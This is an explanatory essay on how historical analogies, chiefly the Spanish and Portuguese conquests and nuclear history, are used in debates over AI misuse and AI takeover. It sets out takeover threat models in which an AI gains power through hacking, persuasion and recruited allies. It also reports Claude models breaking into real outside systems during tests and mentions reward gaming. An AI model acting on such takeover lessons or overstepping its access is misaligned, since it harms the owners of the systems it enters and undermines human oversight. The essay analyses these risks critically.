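# Historical analogies in the debate over present AI misuse and future AI risk

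## What is being compared with AI, and what is the dispute about?

People debating the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue by historical analogy. They liken AI to a past episode, such as a colonial conquest, the first use of a new weapon or the nuclear arms race, and draw a conclusion about what to expect or what to do. People on both sides of a disagreement about priorities use such analogies. Some want governments, companies and researchers to deal first with the harm AI does today and the ways people abuse it, while others give priority to the dangers of systems more capable than today's.

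The same historical case can be used to argue about both present AI misuse and future AI risk. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521 with the help of large numbers of local allies. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, now a prominent forecaster of AI progress, treated the conquest as a warning of takeover, in which a small group or an AI system seizes power over a society or the world. He reasoned that if so small a force could win with a modest advantage, an AI system might too. Couldry and Mejias (2025), in *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US*, instead compare Cortés with Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency was then gaining access to US federal data. They present Cortés as an early example of a lawless individual whose seizures ended in an alliance with the state. The comparison is part of their larger theory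 of "data colonialism", which Mejias and Couldry (2024), in *Data Grab*, define as a social order in which companies grow rich by continuously extracting data from people's lives, as colonisers once grew rich on land.

These readings are compatible, because Kokotajlo asks who could win a future contest, while Couldry and Mejias ask who is taking what from whom today. In 2018, James Pinkerton had already combined the two in *Meet the New Conquistadors*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative. He wrote that the founders of technology companies shared the small numbers, skill and bravado of the Spanish, and used those qualities to explain how Google took the newspapers' advertising revenue.

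### Two questions in one phrase

People often describe the disagreement as near-term misuse versus long-term risk, which combines a question about time with a question about cause. The question about time is whether the harm comes from systems already in use or from more capable ones that do not exist yet. The question about cause is whether a person does the harm with an AI system or the system does something that nobody in charge of it wanted.

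*Misuse* is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud. *Present harm* is harm from AI systems already in use, whether or not anyone intends it. It includes, for example, a hiring program that marks down one group of applicants without its owner's knowledge. *Future capability risk* is danger from AI systems more capable than today's, through either misuse or loss of control. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions in ways people cannot correct.

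| | A person causes the harm | The AI system causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems in use now** | Someone spreads a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated video, to mislead voters | A model under test breaks into an outside organisation's real computer systems |
| **More capable future systems** | A terrorist group uses AI that automates research to develop a new weapon in secret | An AI system with goals unlike its makers' takes power and resists being switched off |

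"Near-term misuse versus long-term risk" covers only the top left and bottom right of this table. Future misuse is a large omission. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, the source of the terrorist example, surveys ways in which human decisions about very powerful AI could lead to extinction or something as bad, including wars fought with AI-designed weapons and dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent. Martin started from a 2019 survey of researchers, whose median answers put around 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios. The researchers had little confidence in their answers (a median of 2 on a scale of 7), and Martin's own ratings of each scenario rest on intuition. Still, someone who worries mainly about what a government could do with AI in a few years has no obvious side in a dispute between misuse and future risk.

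The unfair hiring program fits neither column of the table well, since nobody intended the harm and the program was not pursuing a goal of its own. Martin would count such cases on the human side, because Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including careless ones. Most people would not say that a negligent employer had misused AI. The difference matters when a writer claims that history is full of misuse, because the number of cases depends heavily on whether carelessness is included.

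### How the dispute formed

The disagreement involves two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes AI ethics as the study of concerns that today's technology already raises, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume. AI safety is mainly about what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and about existential risk, the possibility that such a system takes over the world and perhaps exterminates people. Both fields want AI to benefit society, and much work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) belongs to both, but relations between them have been poor. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a November 2022 talk that months earlier he had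 thought the two names meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this exaggerates the hostility, though less than one might wish.

The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Among other work, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already occurring: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration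 of power in a few hands. Their objection concerned the cause of harm as much as its timing, since they insisted that harm follows from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the kind of priority it gives to pandemics and nuclear war. They offered no argument for the comparison, so readers had to work out for themselves whether AI resembles nuclear war in the size of the danger, the way it might arise or the remedies available.

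Critics answered, as they still do, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. But how much that would matter depends on whether the catastrophe is a real possibility. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right there is a strong case for spending the effort elsewhere. Häggström, who says openly that his own work is mostly on the safety side, sets out the opposing case in three premises:

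- It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the mental abilities that matter for taking over the world.
- People could build it in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless its makers take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

Historical cases have limited relevance to this argument. A conquest such as the fall of the Aztec empire might support its unstated assumption that superior ability is enough to overcome an opponent who starts with far more people and resources. It is not evidence about whether engineers can build such a machine or what goals the machine would have. The critics have less to prove with history, since nobody doubts that technology companies exist and collect data. They have to show that a comparison with colonialism explains something about those companies that a plainer description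 would miss.

Some people who take a side also accept the other side's concern. Hinton considers the replacement of humans by smarter digital minds a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he also says that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. He is ranking the two concerns, and analogies with conquests and bombs are supposed to help people make this kind of ranking.

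### How far off is "long-term"?

As early as 2024, Häggström wanted to retire the phrase "long-term" because he thought it was confusing to use it for something leading experts expected within the decade. The most ambitious forecast of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, had put the median date for AI that transforms civilisation about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

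By late 2026, some forecasts put AI that could outperform human experts about a year away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without it. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts change a good deal. In August, Kokotajlo, a co-author and the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of such a researcher before 2029. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their own earlier scenario. Tests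 of existing models provide firmer evidence. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and tested whether OpenAI's models could find one unaided. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic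 judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The Anthropic incidents belong in the top right of the table, with a reservation. Loss of control means that a model does what its makers do not want and that people cannot correct it. The incidents met only the first condition, because Anthropic identified and reported the behaviour, which a human mistake had made possible. Even so, the table's division by cause is now more useful than its division by time, because it is hard to keep treating the rows as two different eras. A model that can break into a hardened network already exists, and both a criminal who gets past its safeguards and a developer who loses track of it are present problems.

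### Fifty-five comparisons, and the few that matter here

People compare AI with much more than conquests and bombs. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, a substitute for labour) and what side-effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk). Maas attaches policy implications to each analogy. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will look to product safety rules, while someone who thinks of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will think about races between states and the spread of the technology to more states.

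An analogy can apparently shift opinion somewhat without overturning it, judging by a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, which was about crime rather than AI. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures modelled on public health. A majority of the second group still favoured law and order, but it was a smaller majority than in the first.

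Most of the 55 analogies compare AI to a kind of thing, not an event. Calling AI a brain or a tool makes a claim about its nature but doesn't identify winners or losers. Comparisons with electricity and the Industrial Revolution are more historical, and writers use them to argue about AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws on industrialisation to predict turbulence in the labour market, with displacement often coming before widespread benefits, and keeps the nuclear comparison for catastrophic and irreversible risks. The economic comparisons are of limited help in deciding which dangers to put first. They suggest that a society will have a hard few decades and then adjust, which settles the question only if people can adjust to the worst outcome.

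Makrehchi finds the historical record reassuring, arguing that no past upheaval was a true break and that institutions eventually caught up with each one. One example is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which Makrehchi describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". Those states and markets were largely the conquerors'. Pinkerton, writing in The American Conservative, says that up to 90% of the indigenous population died. People who fear AI takeover and people who object to data colonialism could both reply that the losing side had no later period of adjustment to look forward to.

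Much of the argument relies on colonial, military and nuclear cases because they involve severe harm, some of it irreparable, that one party does to another or that many parties risk together. Colonial history has a stronger side and a weaker side, and a writer can cast either AI systems or AI companies as the stronger. Maas's list has no colonial entry by name (the nearest are AI as a "tool of power concentration or control" and as hidden human labour), but colonial language is common in the debate. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Nick Srnicek's *Silicon Empires*, both from 2025, among recent books that use it, and puts the citations of Couldry and Mejias's 2018 article on data colonialism at more than 2,000. Military cases involve people who choose to use a new means of killing on other people, so they belong with misuse, present and future. Nuclear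 weapons are harder to place. Physicists worried about the bomb before anyone had built one, which makes it the favourite precedent of those who want to prepare for future AI, but humans decided to build it and to drop it.

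## How can one past event support a claim about AI?

Cortés conquered Mexico once, in circumstances that will not recur, and no AI system has ever taken over a country. A writer who argues from the conquest to the danger of AI is using a pattern of reasoning that philosophers have studied for a long time, mostly with examples from science. In outline:

1. The past case had a feature F and an outcome O.
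2. AI has F too.
3. So AI will probably lead to something like O.

An argument from analogy never makes its conclusion certain, and the support it gives can be very weak. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) includes an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument on the grounds that people knew too little about the planets' other properties. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive in 1933, given that Reid had concluded only that life elsewhere was "not unreasonable".

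### Which similarities count

Adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities have nothing to do with the outcome and some make it less likely. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today, which is also freezing, than like the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold is bad for life, so the microbes are, if anything, a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars.

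Arguments from conquest can go wrong in the same way. Cortés was heavily outnumbered, and an AI system that tried to seize power might be too. This similarity makes the analogy look closer, but it also makes the AI system less likely to succeed, because being outnumbered was an obstacle Cortés had to overcome.

Bartha's own test requires a clear connection, within the past case, between the shared feature and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. His simplest example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Whether the guess is reasonable depends on whether anything the proof about rectangles relies on is missing in three dimensions, not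 on how much boxes resemble rectangles in general.

An argument from a past event can't be stronger than the explanation of that event, and historians dispute such explanations. Kokotajlo's argument assumes that a modest advantage allowed a small force to win. If the force won mainly because of its local allies, an AI system's ability to recruit allies would matter more than a technological lead.

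The same test shows which differences damage the argument and which are harmless. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a blog post, lists many differences between AI and dangerous pathogens. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which researchers increasingly understand, whereas AI could do harm through computer systems, courts, markets or infrastructure. Laboratories that handle pathogens have established safety standards, and AI developers had nothing comparable when the post appeared. The post finds these differences more compelling than the similarities. A commenter replied that such an overall judgement is no more possible than saying whether two people are alike, since they can have nearly identical hearts and quite different tastes in films. The two came close to agreeing by the end. The author accepted the specific claim that COVID-19 showed the need to act early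 against anything that grows exponentially, but rejected the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

### Analogies in government

Political leaders rely on this kind of reasoning under pressure. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". It can help, as when John F. Kennedy drew on Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War began to handle the Cuban missile crisis. But the article describes such deep study as exceptional, because officials seldom have time to learn more history than they absorb from their surroundings.

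The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May included Harry Truman's decision to send troops to South Korea in June 1950 among their cases of American administrations using history badly. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they supported the decision but thought Truman prone to false analogies. Their view of Truman's decision illustrates that refuting an analogy doesn't refute its conclusion, so showing that AI companies are nothing like conquistadors doesn't show that they are harmless.

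Neustadt and May also designed a remedy, which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes in War on the Rocks. Before looking for a precedent, officials were to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were only presuming about the features that set the present situation apart from the past. When someone raised an analogy, officials were to list the similarities and differences. For AI takeover, it is now known that a model can break into a hardened test network unaided. It is unclear whether developers would notice and stop a model that did this on its own initiative. For now, it is mostly a presumption that a far more capable system would have aims of its own and pursue them against human resistance. Comparing AI to Cortés means assuming all three, including the aims, which Cortés clearly had.

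### Four jobs for a past case

Whether an analogy is good enough depends on what a writer uses it for. According to Bartha, calling an idea "plausible" can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. He thinks it wise to keep these meanings separate because neither can be reliably converted into the other. In the AI debate, it helps to distinguish four uses of analogy.

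| Job | What the writer wants to do | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Illustration** | Make an idea vivid or easier to grasp | A clear picture, which is not evidence |
| **Existence proof** | Show that something can happen | One real case, alike in the respects that matter |
| **Base rate** | Estimate how often something happens | All comparable cases, failures included |
| **Template** | Recommend an institution or programme as a model | Evidence that the original worked, and that whatever made it work is also available for AI |

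Analogies usually go wrong when a case that suits one purpose is used for a more demanding one. In particular, people can easily mistake a good illustration for a forecast. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on forecasting, recommends using stories to convey a risk but warns against using them to predict one. Most stories are too specific to be probable, and they follow a short, simple chain of causes, while real events have many causes at once.

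### Precedents for thirteen risks

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is the most thorough source of existence proofs. It catalogues historical cases for thirteen ways superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. Miller argues that fears about superintelligence match "recurring failure modes in our world", so they are not fantasy just because nobody has built such a system. The precedents for takeover include Cortés, Pizarro and the Normans, but many of the others do not involve conquest.

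The Ottoman Janissaries illustrate the danger of depending on a powerful servant. The state took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them the sultan's legal slaves, with no ties to anyone else. They became a disciplined infantry and stayed loyal for generations. Later they mutinied over pay, killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked military modernisation, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. This history refutes the claim that shaping a servant from childhood guarantees obedience. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Janissaries turned on the court after acquiring wealth, roots in Istanbul and a shared interest in their own privileges, and people disagree about whether AI systems could acquire anything like a shared interest.

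Other precedents in the catalogue apply to AI more directly. Buyers of milk powder in China tested it for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, so suppliers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The powder passed the tests, and infants who drank the milk suffered kidney damage and in some cases died. The cause was a reward tied to a measurement that could be met without providing what people wanted. Developers who train AI systems to score well on a measurement create the same situation, however the systems work internally. The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 is a closer precedent still, because it involved software. Faulty code lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes while engineers tried to work out what to switch off. By Bartha's test these are better analogies than the conquests, though they prove less. They establish that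 a mechanism is real, but the damage fell far short of ending human control.

Miller sometimes claims more than the precedents can support. Near the beginning, Miller writes that "History often shows that the stronger party dictates the future", and in the conclusion that the losing side makes the same mistake "again and again". These are claims about frequency, and a list of disasters can't support them. The chapter on hired soldiers includes the Praetorian Guard, who auctioned off the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, which marched on Moscow in 2023, but leaves out the Pope's Swiss Guard, which has protected popes, with interruptions, since 1506. Miller appears to accept this criticism, having agreed in an online comment, apparently about this essay, that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". The length of the list isn't evidence either, because Miller wrote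 it with extensive help from an AI system, and anyone with such help can now produce a long list of precedents for almost anything.

### Three successes out of how many?

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose that *n* comparable attempts have produced *s* successes, and that nothing else is known about the chance of success. Laplace's starting point is to treat every possible success rate *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each rate then gets a weight of *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), which is how probable the observed record would be if *p* were the true rate. The weighted average of all the rates is the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

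(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In an invented example, a writer knows of three small expeditions that attacked large empires, and all three won. A historian then searches the archives for expeditions that sank, starved or surrendered.

| Invented record | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| No cases at all | 50% |
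| 1 success in 1 attempt | 67% |
| 3 successes in 3 attempts | 80% |
| 3 successes in 6 attempts | 50% |
| 3 successes in 60 attempts | about 6% |

Judged only by three famous victories, small expeditions look likely to succeed. Adding 57 forgotten failures makes success look very unlikely, and just three failures would return the estimate to its starting point of 50%. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a single success raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. Even this is too generous for most historical analogies, because the rule assumes that the recorded attempts are a fair sample. If a writer picked a case because it succeeded, its success is no evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

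People who want to reassure also choose only the examples that support their view. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts that AI threatens humanity, listed old fears that look foolish now: Socrates worried that writing would ruin people's memories, and the Catholic Church opposed the printing press. His list did not include warnings that came true, such as those from the 1920s about lead in petrol.

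Even with a full count, people can disagree about which attempts are comparable. Failures can also mean different things. In its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*, the research group AI Impacts looked for past efforts to prepare for distant dangers. It wanted to know whether humanity had failed to solve problems in advance because the attempts failed or because nobody tried.

 

Even when a danger has a low base rate, the right response depends on how bad the outcome would be. A 6% chance of losing control of the future justifies far more effort than a 6% chance of losing a trade war.

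### Should people stop arguing this way?

Some people in the AI safety debate want far fewer analogies. They complain that a comparison meant to explain an idea ends up replacing an argument, and leaves the audience with a detailed picture of future AI that nobody has defended. Choosing analogies selectively makes this worse. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult. The chimpanzee shows that a good upbringing can fail, and a golden retriever would show that it can work, but neither helps anyone judge which is more likely for AI. The critics would rather argue directly about how AI systems work, or collect every relevant case and count the outcomes.

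One reply is that often nothing better is available. The systems in dispute don't exist yet, and no theory predicts how they will behave. Some critics expect AI to remain broadly friendly because people will keep training it on human writing and selecting it for human purposes. That is an informal extrapolation from today's systems, and it is not obviously more reliable than a comparison with animals.

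Others would keep analogies but rank them below base rates, and base rates below worked-out models. On this view, it is fair to answer one analogy with another, provided both sides soon move on to whether the cases are alike in the way that matters. A related suggestion is to pair each analogy with a rival, such as the chimpanzee with the retriever, and say where AI probably falls between them.

Pairing is a good habit because it makes the writer's choice visible. Ranking matters more as evidence about real systems accumulates. Anyone who wants to show that a trained model may do what its makers don't want can now cite Anthropic's reports of Claude models breaking into outside systems, and has less need for an analogy with chimpanzees. Darwin's use of analogy is a reasonable model. He said the comparison with selective breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree",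 which was enough to justify checking whether natural selection explained the facts.

### A defence of loose analogies

A more ambitious defence comes from Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, who argues that a comparison can be valuable even when the two things differ a great deal. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to derive lessons for AI, and followed up the reference lists. She kept 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas:

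- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead the work, and that people disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that many of the 43 works use the analogy in ways that don't depend on close similarity. Some borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Others take warnings from nuclear policies that failed, or from successful ones that would not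 work for AI. Still others use the radical proposals of the 1940s, such as international control of all dangerous nuclear activities, to make equally bold ideas about AI respectable.

The review has its own selection problem. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend would probably not be among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how people apply the analogy when they find it useful, but weaker evidence of how often it proves useful to those who try it.

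Her defence is also less useful for deciding which risk to put first. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and ranking risks calls mainly for prediction. Choosing between work on fraud and work on loss of control requires estimates of how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much the work would reduce it. The concept of deterrence supplies none of these estimates. It may even skew the choice without anyone noticing, because a person who describes AI in the vocabulary of nuclear strategy is already thinking about catastrophes between states rather than biased hiring programs.

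Warnings do involve prediction, so they again depend on similarity between the past and present cases. "This plan failed in 1946, so a similar plan for AI will fail" is a sound warning only if whatever made the first plan fail is present again. When a warning rests on a difference, as when scholars doubt that inspectors could monitor software the way they monitor uranium, most of the evidence comes from facts about software. Past examples of bold options have the best claim to affect priorities, since a danger people can reduce deserves more effort than an equally large one they can't. But the fact that people once proposed a remedy doesn't show that it would work, and nations never adopted the radical proposals of the 1940s.

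So a past case meant to help rank the risks must pass a stricter test than Hatz's, and three questions cover most of that test.

- **What caused the outcome?** If historians disagree about why a side won or a treaty held, the argument about AI inherits their disagreement.
- **Which cases did the writer leave out?** Failed invasions, arms races that fizzled out and warnings that came to nothing are harder to find than the famous cases, and they can reverse the lesson.
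- **Which cell of the two-by-two table does the case bear on?** Taken literally, Cortés was a person who used superior weapons against other people, which makes the conquest a precedent for misuse. To turn it into a precedent for loss of control, a writer has to put the AI system in Cortés's place.

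## Do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show that a small advantage can be decisive?

In the early sixteenth century, forces of between 168 and about a thousand Europeans brought down the two largest empires in the Americas and seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used these campaigns to answer a common argument against worrying about AI takeover. The argument is that a new AI system will start with no army, no territory and little money, so it could seize the world only with a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined. People who doubt that an AI could gain such a lead will therefore doubt that it could take over. Kokotajlo replied that conquerors have sometimes succeeded without such an advantage. He also warned that he was no historian and that three cases prove nothing about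 AI, though he called them "suggestive".

### Three campaigns

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports of the Indian Ocean |
| **Dates** | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572, counting the later rebellions | 1506–1513 |
| **European soldiers** | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at the start | Usually about 1,000 |
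| **Local help** | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some Inca generals and their forces | Allies gained from local conflicts |
| **Epidemic or civil war** | Smallpox, partway through | Both, before he arrived | Neither |

Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannons, and destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. On the march inland he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. The expedition was illegal, and Cortés's superiors sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He surprised it, defeated it and enlisted the survivors. By July 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan had risen against the Spanish, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés took shelter in Tlaxcala,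 a city-state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned in 1521 with an army in which no more than about one soldier in eighty was Spanish.

Pizarro reached Peru just after Atahualpa had beaten his brother in a war for the Inca throne. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed his retinue and seized him. The Spanish issued orders through him for months, then killed him and took Cuzco, the capital, with local help. They continued to rule through puppet rulers, but one of them, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

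Albuquerque wanted to control trade, not to rule whole empires. He helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports in the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's commerce. Kokotajlo counts the plan as complete by 1513. Albuquerque had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro, but some of his enemies had more cannons. His campaign matters a great deal to the argument because neither disease nor civil war helped him.

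### What the conquests are supposed to teach

Kokotajlo drew four lessons and applied each of them to AI.

- A conqueror can start with a tiny share of the world's resources, so an AI system would not need a great power behind it from the beginning.
- Its technology and cunning can be better "but not that much better". An AI system might need no new physical inventions, only superior software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and persuading people.
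- It can start out knowing very little. Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire, and an AI system that broke out of its training environment could also learn as it went.
- It can be divided. Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest, so AI systems might displace humans while competing fiercely with one another.

In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained how so few people could achieve so much. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. The newcomer doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because a first victory brings allies, the allies help win the next fight, and some rivals change sides without fighting.

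The discussion after the talk improved on this model. Kokotajlo said he would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires about ten thousand times their size. Someone replied, and he agreed, that a multiplier was the wrong way to think about it, because conquest spreads like an epidemic if each conquest makes the next one easier. Once the initial lead passes some threshold, the final extent depends less on the size of the lead than on how many people there are to conquer.

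An epidemic model explains how a modest lead could have an enormous result, but it makes it puzzling that no empire has ever covered the world. Another participant had estimated that large premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that distance, language barriers and fading loyalty make large empires hard to hold together. AI systems that speak every language and communicate instantly might not face the same limits, but the conquests can't support that claim, because they were takeovers of regions.

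### Smallpox and civil war

Critics of the essay focused on disease. Matthew Barnett argued that the Spanish won mainly because they had much more resistance to Old World diseases than the people they conquered. Smallpox had apparently reached Peru before Pizarro and killed both the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which started the civil war. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where European diseases gave the invaders no such advantage. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Incas. If he is right, the conquests are a reason to worry about AI systems that could engineer a pandemic, but they provide little evidence about whether a small lead in skill can be decisive.

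Kokotajlo at first partly conceded, adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He later withdrew it, saying that three long history books had confirmed his original claims. In the exchange with Barnett, he had pointed out that disease did not help Albuquerque and that smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. He also argued that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, the Spanish would still have faced odds of a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one.

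Barnett thought that this badly understated the damage. He argued that when most of a population dies, commanders die too, fields go untended and survivors don't know whom to blame, so a society that loses 90% of its people might lose 99.9% of its power. On that assumption, the odds against the Spanish fall to ten to one, about what Kokotajlo would have expected their equipment to overcome anyway. Kokotajlo replied that the first epidemics had killed closer to 50% of the population than 90%, and that the Black Death, which was about as deadly in Europe, had not let small bands of adventurers take over kingdoms there.

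The order of events in Mexico supports his argument, because Cortés had held the emperor hostage and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. His predictions, written down before he started reading the histories, included 80% confidence that he would come to give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he put the chance above 10% and possibly above 50%. Recording the predictions was good practice, but he also judged whether they had come true, and his main source was William Prescott's account from the 1840s. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and blames Prescott's tradition for the popular picture of brave, resourceful and technologically advanced Europeans as the main actors. Prescott is therefore probably a poor source for judging whether Spanish skill mattered more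 than circumstances.

He should have kept the caveat for Peru. He concluded from his own reading that disease had reduced the number of Inca troops and started the civil war, and nobody knows how 168 men would have fared against a healthy and united empire. His better reply is that the caveat weakens the argument only slightly, because civil wars and other crises are common. An AI system might not have to wait long for one, and a capable enough system might be able to start one.

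### Whose conquest was it?

Many historians now reject the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck calls it misleading, because no small group did. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), one of the eight books in the review, describes the conquistadors as free agents whom later accounts portrayed as royal soldiers. Many Black Africans and many more Indigenous people fought alongside them. Restall has since come to regret even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often proposed the alliances themselves. Stefan Rinke, whose work is also under review, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a war among Mesoamerican peoples, some of whom used the Spanish to get rid of their imperial rulers.

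Much of this fits the theory of takeover by diplomacy, in which a minority wins by recruiting the majority. It is harder to explain why the Spanish, who made up about 1% of the army, ended up in charge. Kokotajlo asked why no ambitious local ruler had exploited the Spaniards' quarrels in the same way. He answered that cunning was part of the reason but that it was "mostly other things", and that the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered. This explanation is nearly circular, since it attributes their success to whatever qualities success required.

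Disease may explain Spain's lasting dominance in Mexico better than it explains the Spanish victories in battle. Barnett observed that neither the Aztecs nor the peoples who had fought them survived in great numbers, while the Spanish prospered. Cortés might have been able to take Tenochtitlan without smallpox but still have needed it, along with later epidemics, to keep his allies from becoming his rivals. If so, the Spanish won through diplomacy but owed much of their lasting dominance to biological luck. An AI system that gained power through similar diplomacy would still need some way to keep it.

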